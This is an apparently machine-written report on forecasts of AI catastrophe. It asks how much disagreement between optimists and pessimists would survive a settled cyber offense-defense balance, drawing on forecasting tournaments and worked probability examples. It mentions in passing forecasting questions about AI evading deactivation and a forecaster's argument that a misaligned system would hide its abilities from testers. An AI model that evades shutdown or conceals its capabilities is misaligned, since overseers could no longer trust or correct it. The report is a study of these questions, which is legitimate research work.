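# AI risk disagreements that would survive a settled cyber offense-defense balance

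## The two camps and what it means to settle the cyber balance

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some put the chance this century well below 1%, others above 10%. They also disagree about the cyber offense-defense balance, meaning how the cost and success of attacking computer systems compare with those of defending them, and which side AI will help more. This balance comes up often in arguments about catastrophe because hospitals, laboratories and much else run on computers that somebody could break into. If the cyber question were settled and both camps accepted the answer, some of their disagreement about catastrophe would go away, but a good deal would probably remain.

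In this report, the optimist in a disagreement is the person with the lower estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, and the pessimist is the person with the higher one. Neither word is a judgment, and the same person can be the optimist in one disagreement and the pessimist in another.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives an unusually well-documented picture of the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in a field such as AI or biosecurity. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts on AI, from 88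 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| AI causes, by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Global catastrophe, 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe, 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction, 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction, 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

A global catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe, a common term in this literature, includes both extinction and a collapse from which civilization does not recover.

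The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe grows from a third of a percentage point by 2030 to almost ten points by 2100. But the ratio shrinks, with the experts' estimate 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and less than six times for 2100. A claim that two people have moved closer therefore means little without a stated measure. A pessimist who puts the chance at 12% still thinks it far more likely than not that no such catastrophe happens.

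The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds over four months of argument, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The announcement also reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If part of the disagreement comes from a general tendency to expect disaster, discoveries about hacking will not remove that part.

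The experts also don't simply represent their field. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI may have drawn them to the movement, or the movement may have made them concerned, and we can't tell which from the medians.

These beliefs also date from 2022. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31 of that year, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and experts have since published newer forecasts, some in 2026. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions that had been resolved. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI outcomes, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and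 experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The check gives little support for the idea that the pessimists are also right about the danger. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy showed no meaningful correlation with views of long-run risk. Someone can underestimate how fast test scores will rise without underestimating the risk of extinction. Still, an optimist who was calm because they expected AI to arrive late now has less reason to be.

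### Cruxes and conditional probability

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. Suppose two colleagues are guessing whether tomorrow's train will be late. One thinks there is a 50% chance of snow, and the other thinks 10%. Both believe the train has a 60% chance of being late if it snows and a 5% chance if it doesn't. These two figures are conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one thing is if another is true. The first colleague should then put the chance of a late train at 32.5%, and the second at 10.5%. Whether it snows is a crux for both of them.

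In the morning they see snow, and both now put the chance of a late train at 60%. If the first colleague had also distrusted the line's old signals and put the chance of a late train in snow at 80%, they would still be 20 points apart. For AI, the *remaining gap* is the difference between two people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe once both suppose the same cyber outcome.

The tournament's organizers collected some real conditional estimates in a survey afterwards, though about the arrival of advanced AI and not about hacking. They asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labor, had arrived by 2070. As Hadshar reports, the superforecasters who answered had a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100 before that assumption and 1% with it. The experts went from 2% to 6%. (The survey did not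 define extinction as precisely as the tournament had, and only some twenty experts replied, so these numbers are rough.)

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 thus made the superforecasters more than four times as worried. It also widened the gap between them and the experts from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, although the ratio of the experts' figure to theirs fell from nine to six. Agreeing on an important fact need not bring two people's forecasts closer. Whether agreeing on the cyber balance would have the same effect is an empirical question, and a 2023 study of 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI looked for questions whose answers would change their views.

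### Where the cyber dispute stands

Each side gained an example in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organizations, using AI agents to break into systems at the edge of company networks and steal data while a human approved the steps. Here, AI gives attackers scale by letting a small crew work on many victims at once.

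The defenders' example comes from PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, which had contained two serious flaws for about ten years. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws using AI models, and that OpenAI says they did so before any attacker. The maintainers could then publish a repair first. OpenAI has an interest in this account because its models were among those used.

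The head start was short. On October 21 the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had seen no attacks using the flaws. Five days later it added them to its catalog of flaws under active exploitation (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defense has not sped up. Testing a repair and getting everyone to install it still takes time.

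Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives a more fundamental reason to expect attackers to gain more for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Automated tools work well with clear feedback, which attackers get because an attack either works or fails. Good defense often provides no such signal. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage they are trying to prevent, so a human has to weigh each step and answer for it.

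Yet the harm has not clearly followed. Martin noted in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates in recent months, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. Some specialists called what followed "Black October", and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the PHP episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

Some evidence points to an advantage for defenders, or at least a draw. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. The defenders repaired 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, and the attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. When the scoring also required defenders to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But these contests leave out most of what Chismon worries about, such as managers who will not risk an outage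 on a working day.

The sharper dispute in late 2026 is over how long the attackers' lead will last. Yang thinks it could be temporary if AI learns to install repairs without interrupting anything. Galina Antova, who runs a company that sells automated defense, says in Alspach's *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months* (2026) that defenders may gain a permanent lead within 12 to 18 months. *Dichotomies* (2026), a post by Ellis, a security practitioner, accepts that AI could rewrite much of today's software within 18 months but denies that anyone could put the new versions into use that fast. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes a cost disadvantage for defenders that might outlast the transition. The best AI is expensive to run, and a defender has to run it over an entire network, while an attacker can target one part.

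### Two ways to settle it

Supposing that the cyber offense-defense balance is settled requires first defining it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) finds that people use the phrase to mean the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. But comparing two estimates of catastrophe requires one, and a definition based on cost and success is workable.

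Settling the balance also requires determining which side is ahead, not just which side AI helps more. AI could help defenders more than attackers and still leave attackers ahead, if attackers started with a large enough lead. The answer has to cover the whole forecast period, because it could be "attackers in 2027, defenders from 2029", and each camp could quote only the part that supports its view.

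With those choices made, a settled balance is the supposition that both parties know and accept one of these outcomes:

1. Attackers favored. Throughout the period, attackers using AI can break into most of the systems they seriously target, and doing so costs them less than keeping them out would cost the owners.
2. Defenders favored. Throughout the period, the owners of most systems, including small and poorly funded ones, can keep attackers out or contain them quickly, at a cost they can bear.

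Neither outcome determines how many people die. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* reports that two waves of attacks in 2017 did more than $10 billion of economic harm, but that official statistics in most developed countries tend to attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. One reason is that people rarely leave safety entirely to computers. For example, when Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, every plane already in the air landed safely.

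A mixed result is much harder to use. Suppose AI leaves big banks and technology firms well protected but hospitals exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts a similar outcome for what it calls trailing-edge organizations, which spend little on security and cannot adapt quickly. It argues that the overall balance does not describe their risk well. Attacks on hospitals already cause physical harm. The Blavatnik School cites an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 US Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

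An optimist and a pessimist could accept every fact in a mixed result and still draw different conclusions. The optimist would say that the systems able to cause a global catastrophe are safe. The pessimist would point to the hospitals that have to cope with a pandemic, or to the small supplier through which an attacker reaches a large firm. Which of these matters more depends on how a catastrophe would unfold, and they already disagree about that, so their cyber dispute would continue as a dispute about catastrophes. Settling a mixed result properly would take a separate answer for each pairing of attacker and target, and Lohn's six categories of attacker and five of target make thirty pairs.

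Neither version settles how capable AI has become, which Lohn treats as a separate variable. At one level, AI is reliable enough to work without supervision but lacks an expert's originality. At the highest level Lohn considers, AI surpasses the best human experts and is limited only by hard limits of mathematics and computing resources. Defenders could win at either level. Reliable but unoriginal AI might clear the backlog of alerts and repairs that overwhelms security teams, without finding many new ways to attack. Far stronger AI might help write software with a mathematical proof of security. Even a superintelligent attacker could not break such software directly, but it could still attack the proof's assumptions about the hardware.

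Two people who agree that defenders won may have these different worlds in mind, and the second contains an AI that could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to hacking. Learning how the cyber balance was settled can also change someone's beliefs about what AI can do. For example, someone who learns that defenders won because AI rewrote the world's software also learns that AI is capable of this. A clean supposition therefore specifies which side is favored but not why, and leaves each person's beliefs about AI's general ability unchanged as far as possible.

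### Four disagreements that remain

In 2022 the tournament's teams were already arguing about much more than security. In Hadshar's summary of their reasoning, the point that AI might improve security as well as degrade it is one item in a long list. Four disagreements on or close to that list do not depend on who wins in cyberspace:

- Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including where nobody checks, and pessimists think it much harder than optimists do.
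- Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it (whatever the date at which it reaches human ability), and pessimists take seriously a jump too sudden for anyone to correct mistakes.
- Biological uplift is the added ability to cause biological harm that a person gains from AI, compared with having no AI, and the two sides differ over how large it is and how much the practical difficulties of an attack would still protect people.
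- Optimists expect governments, companies and other institutions to notice the danger and restrain AI in time, while pessimists expect competition and the efficiency of handing over control to win out.

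## How to hold cyber fixed when comparing two forecasts

To find out how much those four disagreements matter, one first has to take out the part of the gap that comes from cyber. This takes three numbers from each person, and the arithmetic is the same as for the late train. Let *c* be someone's probability that attackers are favored. If mixed results are left aside, their probability that defenders are favored is 1 − *c*, and their estimate of catastrophe is

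P(catastrophe) = *c* · P(catastrophe | attackers favored) + (1 − *c*) · P(catastrophe | defenders favored)

where the vertical bar means "if". Here is an invented pair, both estimating the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100:

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers are favored (*c*) | 80% | 30% | | |
| Catastrophe if attackers favored | 25% | 2% | 23 | 12.5 |
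| Catastrophe if defenders favored | 15% | 0.5% | 14.5 | 30 |
| Catastrophe overall | 23% | 0.95% | 22.05 | about 24 |

The pessimist's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 15%, and the optimist's is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.5%. Their 50-percentage-point disagreement about who wins in cyberspace accounts for only about an eighth of the gap between these two forecasts.

### Splitting the gap in two

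Demographers faced the same problem when comparing death rates. One town can have a higher death rate than another because more of its people are old, or because its people die at a higher rate at any given age. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to calculate how much of the difference comes from each cause. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the formula and shows that it is a special case of a method economists use on wage gaps. For forecasts, the two cyber outcomes replace the age groups, and the chance of catastrophe under each outcome replaces the death rate at each age.

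The formula rests on a piece of school algebra. For any two products,

xy − x′y′ = (x − x′) · (y + y′)/2 + (y − y′) · (x + x′)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side makes the mixed terms cancel. Now write *a* and *d* for the pessimist's chances of catastrophe if attackers or defenders are favored, and put a prime on the optimist's figures. The gap is (*ca* − *c*′*a*′) + [(1 − *c*)*d* − (1 − *c*′)*d*′]. Applying the identity to each of the two differences and collecting terms gives

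gap = (*c* − *c*′) · (mean of *a* and *a*′ − mean of *d* and *d*′) + [m · (*a* − *a*′) + (1 − m) · (*d* − *d*′)]

where m is the mean of *c* and *c*′. The first part comes from differing beliefs about cyber. It is large only if the two people disagree about who will win *and* the winner makes a large difference to the danger. The second part, in square brackets, comes from differing beliefs about catastrophe once the cyber outcome is known. Nothing is left over.

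For the invented pair, the first part is 0.5 × (13.5 − 7.75) = 2.875 points, or 13% of the gap. The second is 0.55 × 23 + 0.45 × 14.5 = 19.175 points, which is an average of the two gaps that could remain once the pair learned the outcome. If attackers won, they would be 23 points apart, slightly further than they are now. Otherwise they would be 14.5 points apart. The 13% therefore doesn't mean that settling the cyber question would bring them 13% closer.

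Using simple averages is also a choice. As Oaxaca and Sierminska note, either group can serve as the reference. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's 30% for attackers, the pessimist's estimate falls from 23% to 18%, so cyber accounts for 5 points. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's 80%, the optimist's estimate rises only from 0.95% to 1.7%, so cyber accounts for 0.75 points. Kitagawa's figure is halfway between the two. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which would put the 4.25 points between these answers in a separate interaction term. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit by leaving the weight free in the economists' version. Cyber's share of the gap between this pair's forecasts can be anywhere from 3% to 23%, and is 13% if neither person's view gets priority.

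### Points and ratios

If attackers win, the gap between the two people's estimates grows from 22.05 points to 23, but the ratio falls from 24 to 12.5. If defenders win, the gap shrinks to 14.5 points and the ratio rises to 30. Either way, the estimates move closer together by one measure and farther apart by the other.

The difference between two forecasts and their ratio can change in different ways without contradiction. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that doubling everybody's risk changes the differences between people's risks but not the ratios, while adding the same amount to everybody's risk changes the ratios but not the differences. A win for attackers adds 2 points to the pessimist's estimate and 1.05 to the optimist's, which more than doubles the optimist's estimate.

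Percentage points are the right measure for deciding what to do, such as how much to spend on prevention, because one point of risk means the same expected number of deaths whether it takes the total from 1% to 2% or from 22% to 23%. *The impact of alcohol taxation increase on all-cause mortality inequalities in Lithuania* makes a similar argument about death rates. A rate 1.8 times as high for a rare cause of death may matter less to public health than one 1.2 times as high for a common cause.

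Ratios are better than percentage-point differences for comparing how two people read the evidence. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is a change of only 0.1 percentage points, but it takes evidence about as strong as going from 10% to 18%, because each roughly doubles the odds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for a similar reason in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the 2023 study of 22 forecasters. Many of the forecasters were changing their forecasts at low probabilities, where the researchers thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

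But when the smaller estimate is tiny, a slight change in it can greatly change the ratio. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found more variation between countries in relative measures where the numbers were small. If the optimist had said 0.25% instead of 0.5% for a world where defenders win, the ratio would be 60 instead of 30, while the gap in percentage points would hardly change. Probably no one can tell those two probabilities apart. The ratio also depends on whether it compares the chances of catastrophe or the chances of avoiding it. The optimist's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1.29 times the pessimist's overall, 1.31 times if attackers win and 1.17 times if defenders do. A win for attackers therefore widens the disagreement by this measure, as it does in percentage points.

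All this leaves plenty of room to pick the measure that suits one's case. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, warn that the choice can strongly affect whether people judge an inequality to be growing. The safest course is to give both people's estimates and let the reader compute either measure. For dividing a gap into shares, points are simpler because the parts add up to the whole. (Splitting the logarithm of the ratio in the same even-handed way also gives cyber 13% for this pair, but that is a coincidence of the numbers.)

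### When cyber carries most of the gap

In this example, the pessimist still gives attackers an 80% chance of winning and the optimist still gives them 30%. But the pessimist now puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if attackers win and 1% if defenders do, and the optimist puts it at 20% and 0.5%. Both now think that a catastrophe, if it happened, would almost certainly happen in a world where attackers had won. Their overall estimates are 20.2% and 6.35%, and their disagreement about cyber accounts for 10.875 points of that 13.85-point gap, or 79%. Settling who wins would leave them 5 points apart if attackers won and half a point apart if defenders did.

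Rosenberg and colleagues give an even more clear-cut hypothetical, about rapid economic growth instead of cyber. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes explosive growth by 2030, and Bob thinks 44%. Both put the chance of extinction at 90% if that growth happens and below 1% if it doesn't, so Alice's overall estimate is 1% and Bob's is 40%. By Kitagawa's formula, about 99% of the gap comes from their disagreement about how likely that growth is.

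To show that the AI risk debate is "really" about cybersecurity, someone would have to show that most optimists and pessimists disagree about whether cyber offense or defense will have the advantage, roughly agree on how dangerous each outcome would be, and think one outcome far more dangerous than the other. That disagreement alone is not enough, even if it is as large as 50 percentage points.

### Two readings of "if attackers are favored"

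The most serious error in this kind of comparison is answering the wrong question. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish two ways to read a conditional such as "if attackers are favored." Under the *all else equal* reading, described earlier, the forecaster changes only the cyber balance and whatever follows from it. Under the *all things considered* reading, the forecaster also treats the condition as evidence and asks what else is probably true of a world in which attackers came out ahead.

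Judging by their written reasons, most participants in the 2023 study treated the conditions in their questions as evidence about the world, as well as possible causes of change. In the report's example, a new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to make legislators act. A forecaster could therefore think the law helpful and still give a higher chance of catastrophe if it passes.

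Dynomight makes the same point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, against a proposal to base decisions on betting markets. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest the vitamin itself might reduce the risk a little. A bettor who knows someone's vitamin D level can infer a lot about that person, most of it unrelated to vitamins.

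The theory behind the all-else-equal reading comes from work on causation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention sets one variable by overriding its usual causes, without changing the processes that govern the others. In the entry's example of a gas grill, setting the flame with kerosene and a match changes how the meat cooks but not the position of the gas knob, so it would be silly to infer the knob's position from the flame. For AI, general ability corresponds to the knob, and it affects the danger by other routes besides hacking.

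To see what this does to the numbers, suppose the pessimist thinks there is a 70% chance that AI comes to far surpass human experts, and estimates the chance of catastrophe like this:

| | AI far surpasses experts | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers favored | 31% | 11% |
| Defenders favored | 21% | 1% |

A win for attackers adds 10 percentage points at either level of AI ability. If the chance of very capable AI stays at 70% whoever wins, the all-else-equal answers are 0.7 × 31% + 0.3 × 11% = 25% if attackers win and 0.7 × 21% + 0.3 × 1% = 15% if defenders win, the figures the pessimist started with. But the pessimist might also take a win for attackers as a sign of very capable AI, and put the chance of such AI at 80% if attackers won and 30% if defenders did. The all-things-considered answers would then be 27% and 7%.

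The pessimist's overall estimate is still 23%, and no belief about the danger of hacking has changed. Yet cyber's part of the gap with the optimist rises from 2.875 points (13%) to 5.375 (24%), even if the optimist answers as before. A win for defenders now seems to cut the gap to 6.5 points, but with all else equal it would cut it only to 14.5. The difference comes from a disagreement about very capable AI, which the misreading attributes to cyber.

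The error can also make cyber's share look too small. A pessimist who takes a win for defenders as a sign of very capable AI might put the chance of such AI at 90% if defenders won and 65% if attackers did. The answers become 19% and 24%, and cyber's share falls to 7%. Overstating the share seems the more likely mistake, since "attackers won" sounds like bad news about AI generally, but one has to know what the person was picturing to tell which mistake they made.

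One remedy is to imagine that a coin toss decides whether cyber offense or defense is favored, so that the outcome reveals nothing else about the world. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, that betting prices conditional on a *random* decision avoid the same problem. It also helps to write down one's beliefs about AI's general ability first and refer to them when making the forecast for each outcome.

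The drawback of this remedy is that the formula for the overall estimate, which is always exact for all-things-considered answers, can be wrong for all-else-equal answers. It is still exact if the cyber result gives no information about AI ability, or if a win for attackers adds the same amount of danger at every level of ability, as in the table. Suppose instead that hacking matters only when AI is very capable, so that the top row reads 36% and 1%. The pessimist's true overall estimate is then 24.6%, but the weighted average of the all-else-equal answers is 23.4%. The 1.2-point difference comes from cyber and ability together, and assigning it to either one would be arbitrary.

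Two people can also interpret the same condition differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine the alarming ways a condition could come true, while someone who doesn't will imagine it being met on a technicality. With cyber, one person may be thinking of attacks on power grids and the other of card fraud. Their forecasts may then differ partly because they are imagining different worlds, which makes their remaining disagreement look bigger than it is.

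Finally, asking forecasters for both conditional probabilities as well as the overall estimate makes errors easier to catch. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance of catastrophe if an event happened and calculated the chance if it didn't, a method that magnifies small errors. If the pessimist had said 26% for a win by attackers instead of 25%, with the overall 23% and the 80% chance that attackers win unchanged, the calculated figure for a win by defenders would drop from 15% to 11%. Some combinations of answers are impossible. The optimist, who gives 0.95% overall and a 30% chance that attackers win, cannot also give a 4% chance of catastrophe if they do, because that alone would contribute 1.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop thirteen incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

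## A 2023 test with 22 forecasters who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute collected conditional forecasts like these from 22 forecasters on 37 questions, one of them about cyberattacks. The forecasters used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024, and Rosenberg and Karger followed in 2025 with *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

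### Eight weeks of argument

The forecasters were eleven optimists, whom the study calls "skeptics", and eleven pessimists, whom it calls "concerned". In the 2022 tournament, each optimist had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of the optimists were superforecasters. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organizers began their search for pessimists with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project. They expected every pessimist to start above 10%, but three started at 10% or less.

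The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much stricter than the tournament's definition of global catastrophe. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were higher than on the main question, at 1% for the optimists and 32% for the pessimists.

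The optimists put in a median of 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the pessimists put in a median of 31. Participants read, argued on a private forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On each call, the two had to summarize each other's views before suggesting cruxes. The organizers drew 37 forecasting questions from about 250 ideas, and all but one had a deadline around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

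Almost no one adopted the other group's view. The optimists' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the pessimists' from 25% to 20%. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to their opponents' arguments. Although the medians stayed far apart, the most worried optimist ended at 2%, close to the least worried pessimist at 2.4%.

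Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the optimists left out the first point on the pessimists' own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right.

### Two measures of how much a question matters

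*Value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a forecaster who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. The forecaster sees a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The expected size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or 5.6 percentage points. The expected increase and decrease are equal, because anyone who expected to end up more worried on average should already be more worried.

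The study scores the change on a logarithmic scale. If *p* is the estimate now and *r* the estimate once the answer is in, the information gained is

r · log(r/p) + (1 − r) · log[(1 − r)/(1 − p)]

with logarithms to base 10. That comes to 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, and the average, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer, is 0.0045. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person, so this question supplies about 2% of what there is to learn. That sounds feeble, but it is about as good as the best 2030 questions were for the median pessimist.

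Percentages of the maximum also make the two camps easier to compare. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is nearly sure of the outcome, so they have little to learn from any question. To be consistent with that forecast, they can't expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

*Value of discrimination* is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. The study's worked example involves an optimist and a pessimist with the aliases Blake and Yael. Their question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

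| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would drive them further apart, and a no would bring them closer. Weighing these requires a single probability for a pair who disagree about it, and the study uses the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

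The expected gap shrinks by that one point only because Blake thinks a yes, the alarming answer, is less likely than Yael does. Yael can't expect to move on average, so if Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes were used as the weight, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. Two people who agree on how likely an answer is should not expect learning it to narrow their gap in percentage points, however much it matters to them, as long as the pessimist's estimate stays higher.

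### The cyber question

For the cyber question to resolve as yes, two things had to happen before 2030. At least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks had to rely on AI, and an external security breach had to kill or injure at least 100 people. These were the median answers:

| | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe if yes | 21% | 0.12% |
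| Existential catastrophe if no | 21% | 0.10% |

Across the 121 possible pairs of one optimist and one pessimist, the median value of discrimination was zero. On its own, that would prove little. For example, a pair might both give attackers an even chance of winning in cyberspace, with the pessimist seeing a 40% risk of catastrophe if attackers win, the optimist seeing 2%, and both seeing none otherwise. All the danger comes through cyber, yet learning who wins is equally likely to change their 19-point gap to 38 or 0, so the expected change is zero.

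The better evidence is that each group's estimate barely depends on the answer to the cyber question. The question's median value of information was zero for the optimists and 0.0000034 for the pessimists, about one 1,900th of the figure for the pessimists' most informative 2030 question. Kitagawa's formula, applied to the medians, attributes a thousandth of a percentage point of the almost 21-point gap between the groups to the cyber question.

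Of the eight pessimists who gave forecasts on the question, a yes would have made two more worried and three less worried, and the other three would not have changed their forecasts. Four of the ten optimists would have become more worried, and the other six would not have. One of those six, "Eve", appears as an example in the study's public data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*. Eve gave a yes a 15% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 3% either way.

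Some pessimists found the prospect of an alarming result on the METR question reassuring, partly because they thought it would push governments to act. The same reasoning may explain why harmful cyberattacks would reassure some forecasters. If so, the cyber question partly measured confidence in institutions.

### Questions that mattered more

The next table lists the cyber question with seven others. Each forecast is a separate median, so a row may not match any one forecaster's answers. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

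| Question | Chance of yes: pessimists, optimists | Pessimists' estimate: if yes, if no | Optimists' estimate: if yes, if no | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI-assisted cyberattacks | 20%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.12%, 0.10% | no change |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 10.3% wider |
| Alignment solution in principle | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 2.0% wider |
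| Testers find dangerous capabilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1.00%, 0.10% | 5.4% narrower |
| Technology able to cause extinction is on the way | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% | no change |
| War between major powers | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 2.1% narrower |
| Transformative growth by 2070 | 43%, 2% | 26%, 19.8% | 0.50%, 0.10% | 5.3% wider |
| US adopts five of twelve AI policies | 36%, 50% | 18%, 27.8% | 0.10%, 0.14% | 0.05% narrower |

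Alignment dominates the pessimists' list. Their median estimate of the risk would fall to 6% if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates. It would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a theoretical solution that should work. The median optimist's estimate would not change in either case. "Gus", an optimist, said the researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so it would not be much of a reason to follow if they changed their minds.

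This question was the most likely to widen the gap between the camps. Its median pair were "Riley", a pessimist at 30%, and "Claire", an optimist at 0.0000001%. The researchers most likely won't change their minds, in which case Riley will rise to 33.8% and Claire will stay the same.

The optimists' most informative question was similar but about different experts: whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. It was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the optimists, while the question about alignment researchers was worth 2.43% to the pessimists. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people they trust had changed their minds, some good new evidence must have turned up, rather than planning to defer to them. Either way, part of the gap is a disagreement about whose judgment to trust, which no fact about hacking would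 settle.

The METR question did the most to narrow disagreement, and was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs. Optimists tended to distrust theoretical arguments for AI risk but said that a real demonstration would count as evidence, and their median forecast would rise tenfold if the answer were yes. Eight pessimists would become more worried and three less worried, including "Ume", whose forecast would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system clever enough to pass the tests would either hide its abilities or use them, so one that openly showed them was probably aligned.

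The question on lethal technology was whether, by 2030, a panel of 20 top superforecasters would judge it at least 90% likely that something capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. A yes would roughly quadruple the optimists' median forecast. Many optimists thought killing everyone was so hard that AI was unlikely to do it. A yes would make no difference to the median pessimist, and many pessimists already assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI would find a way.

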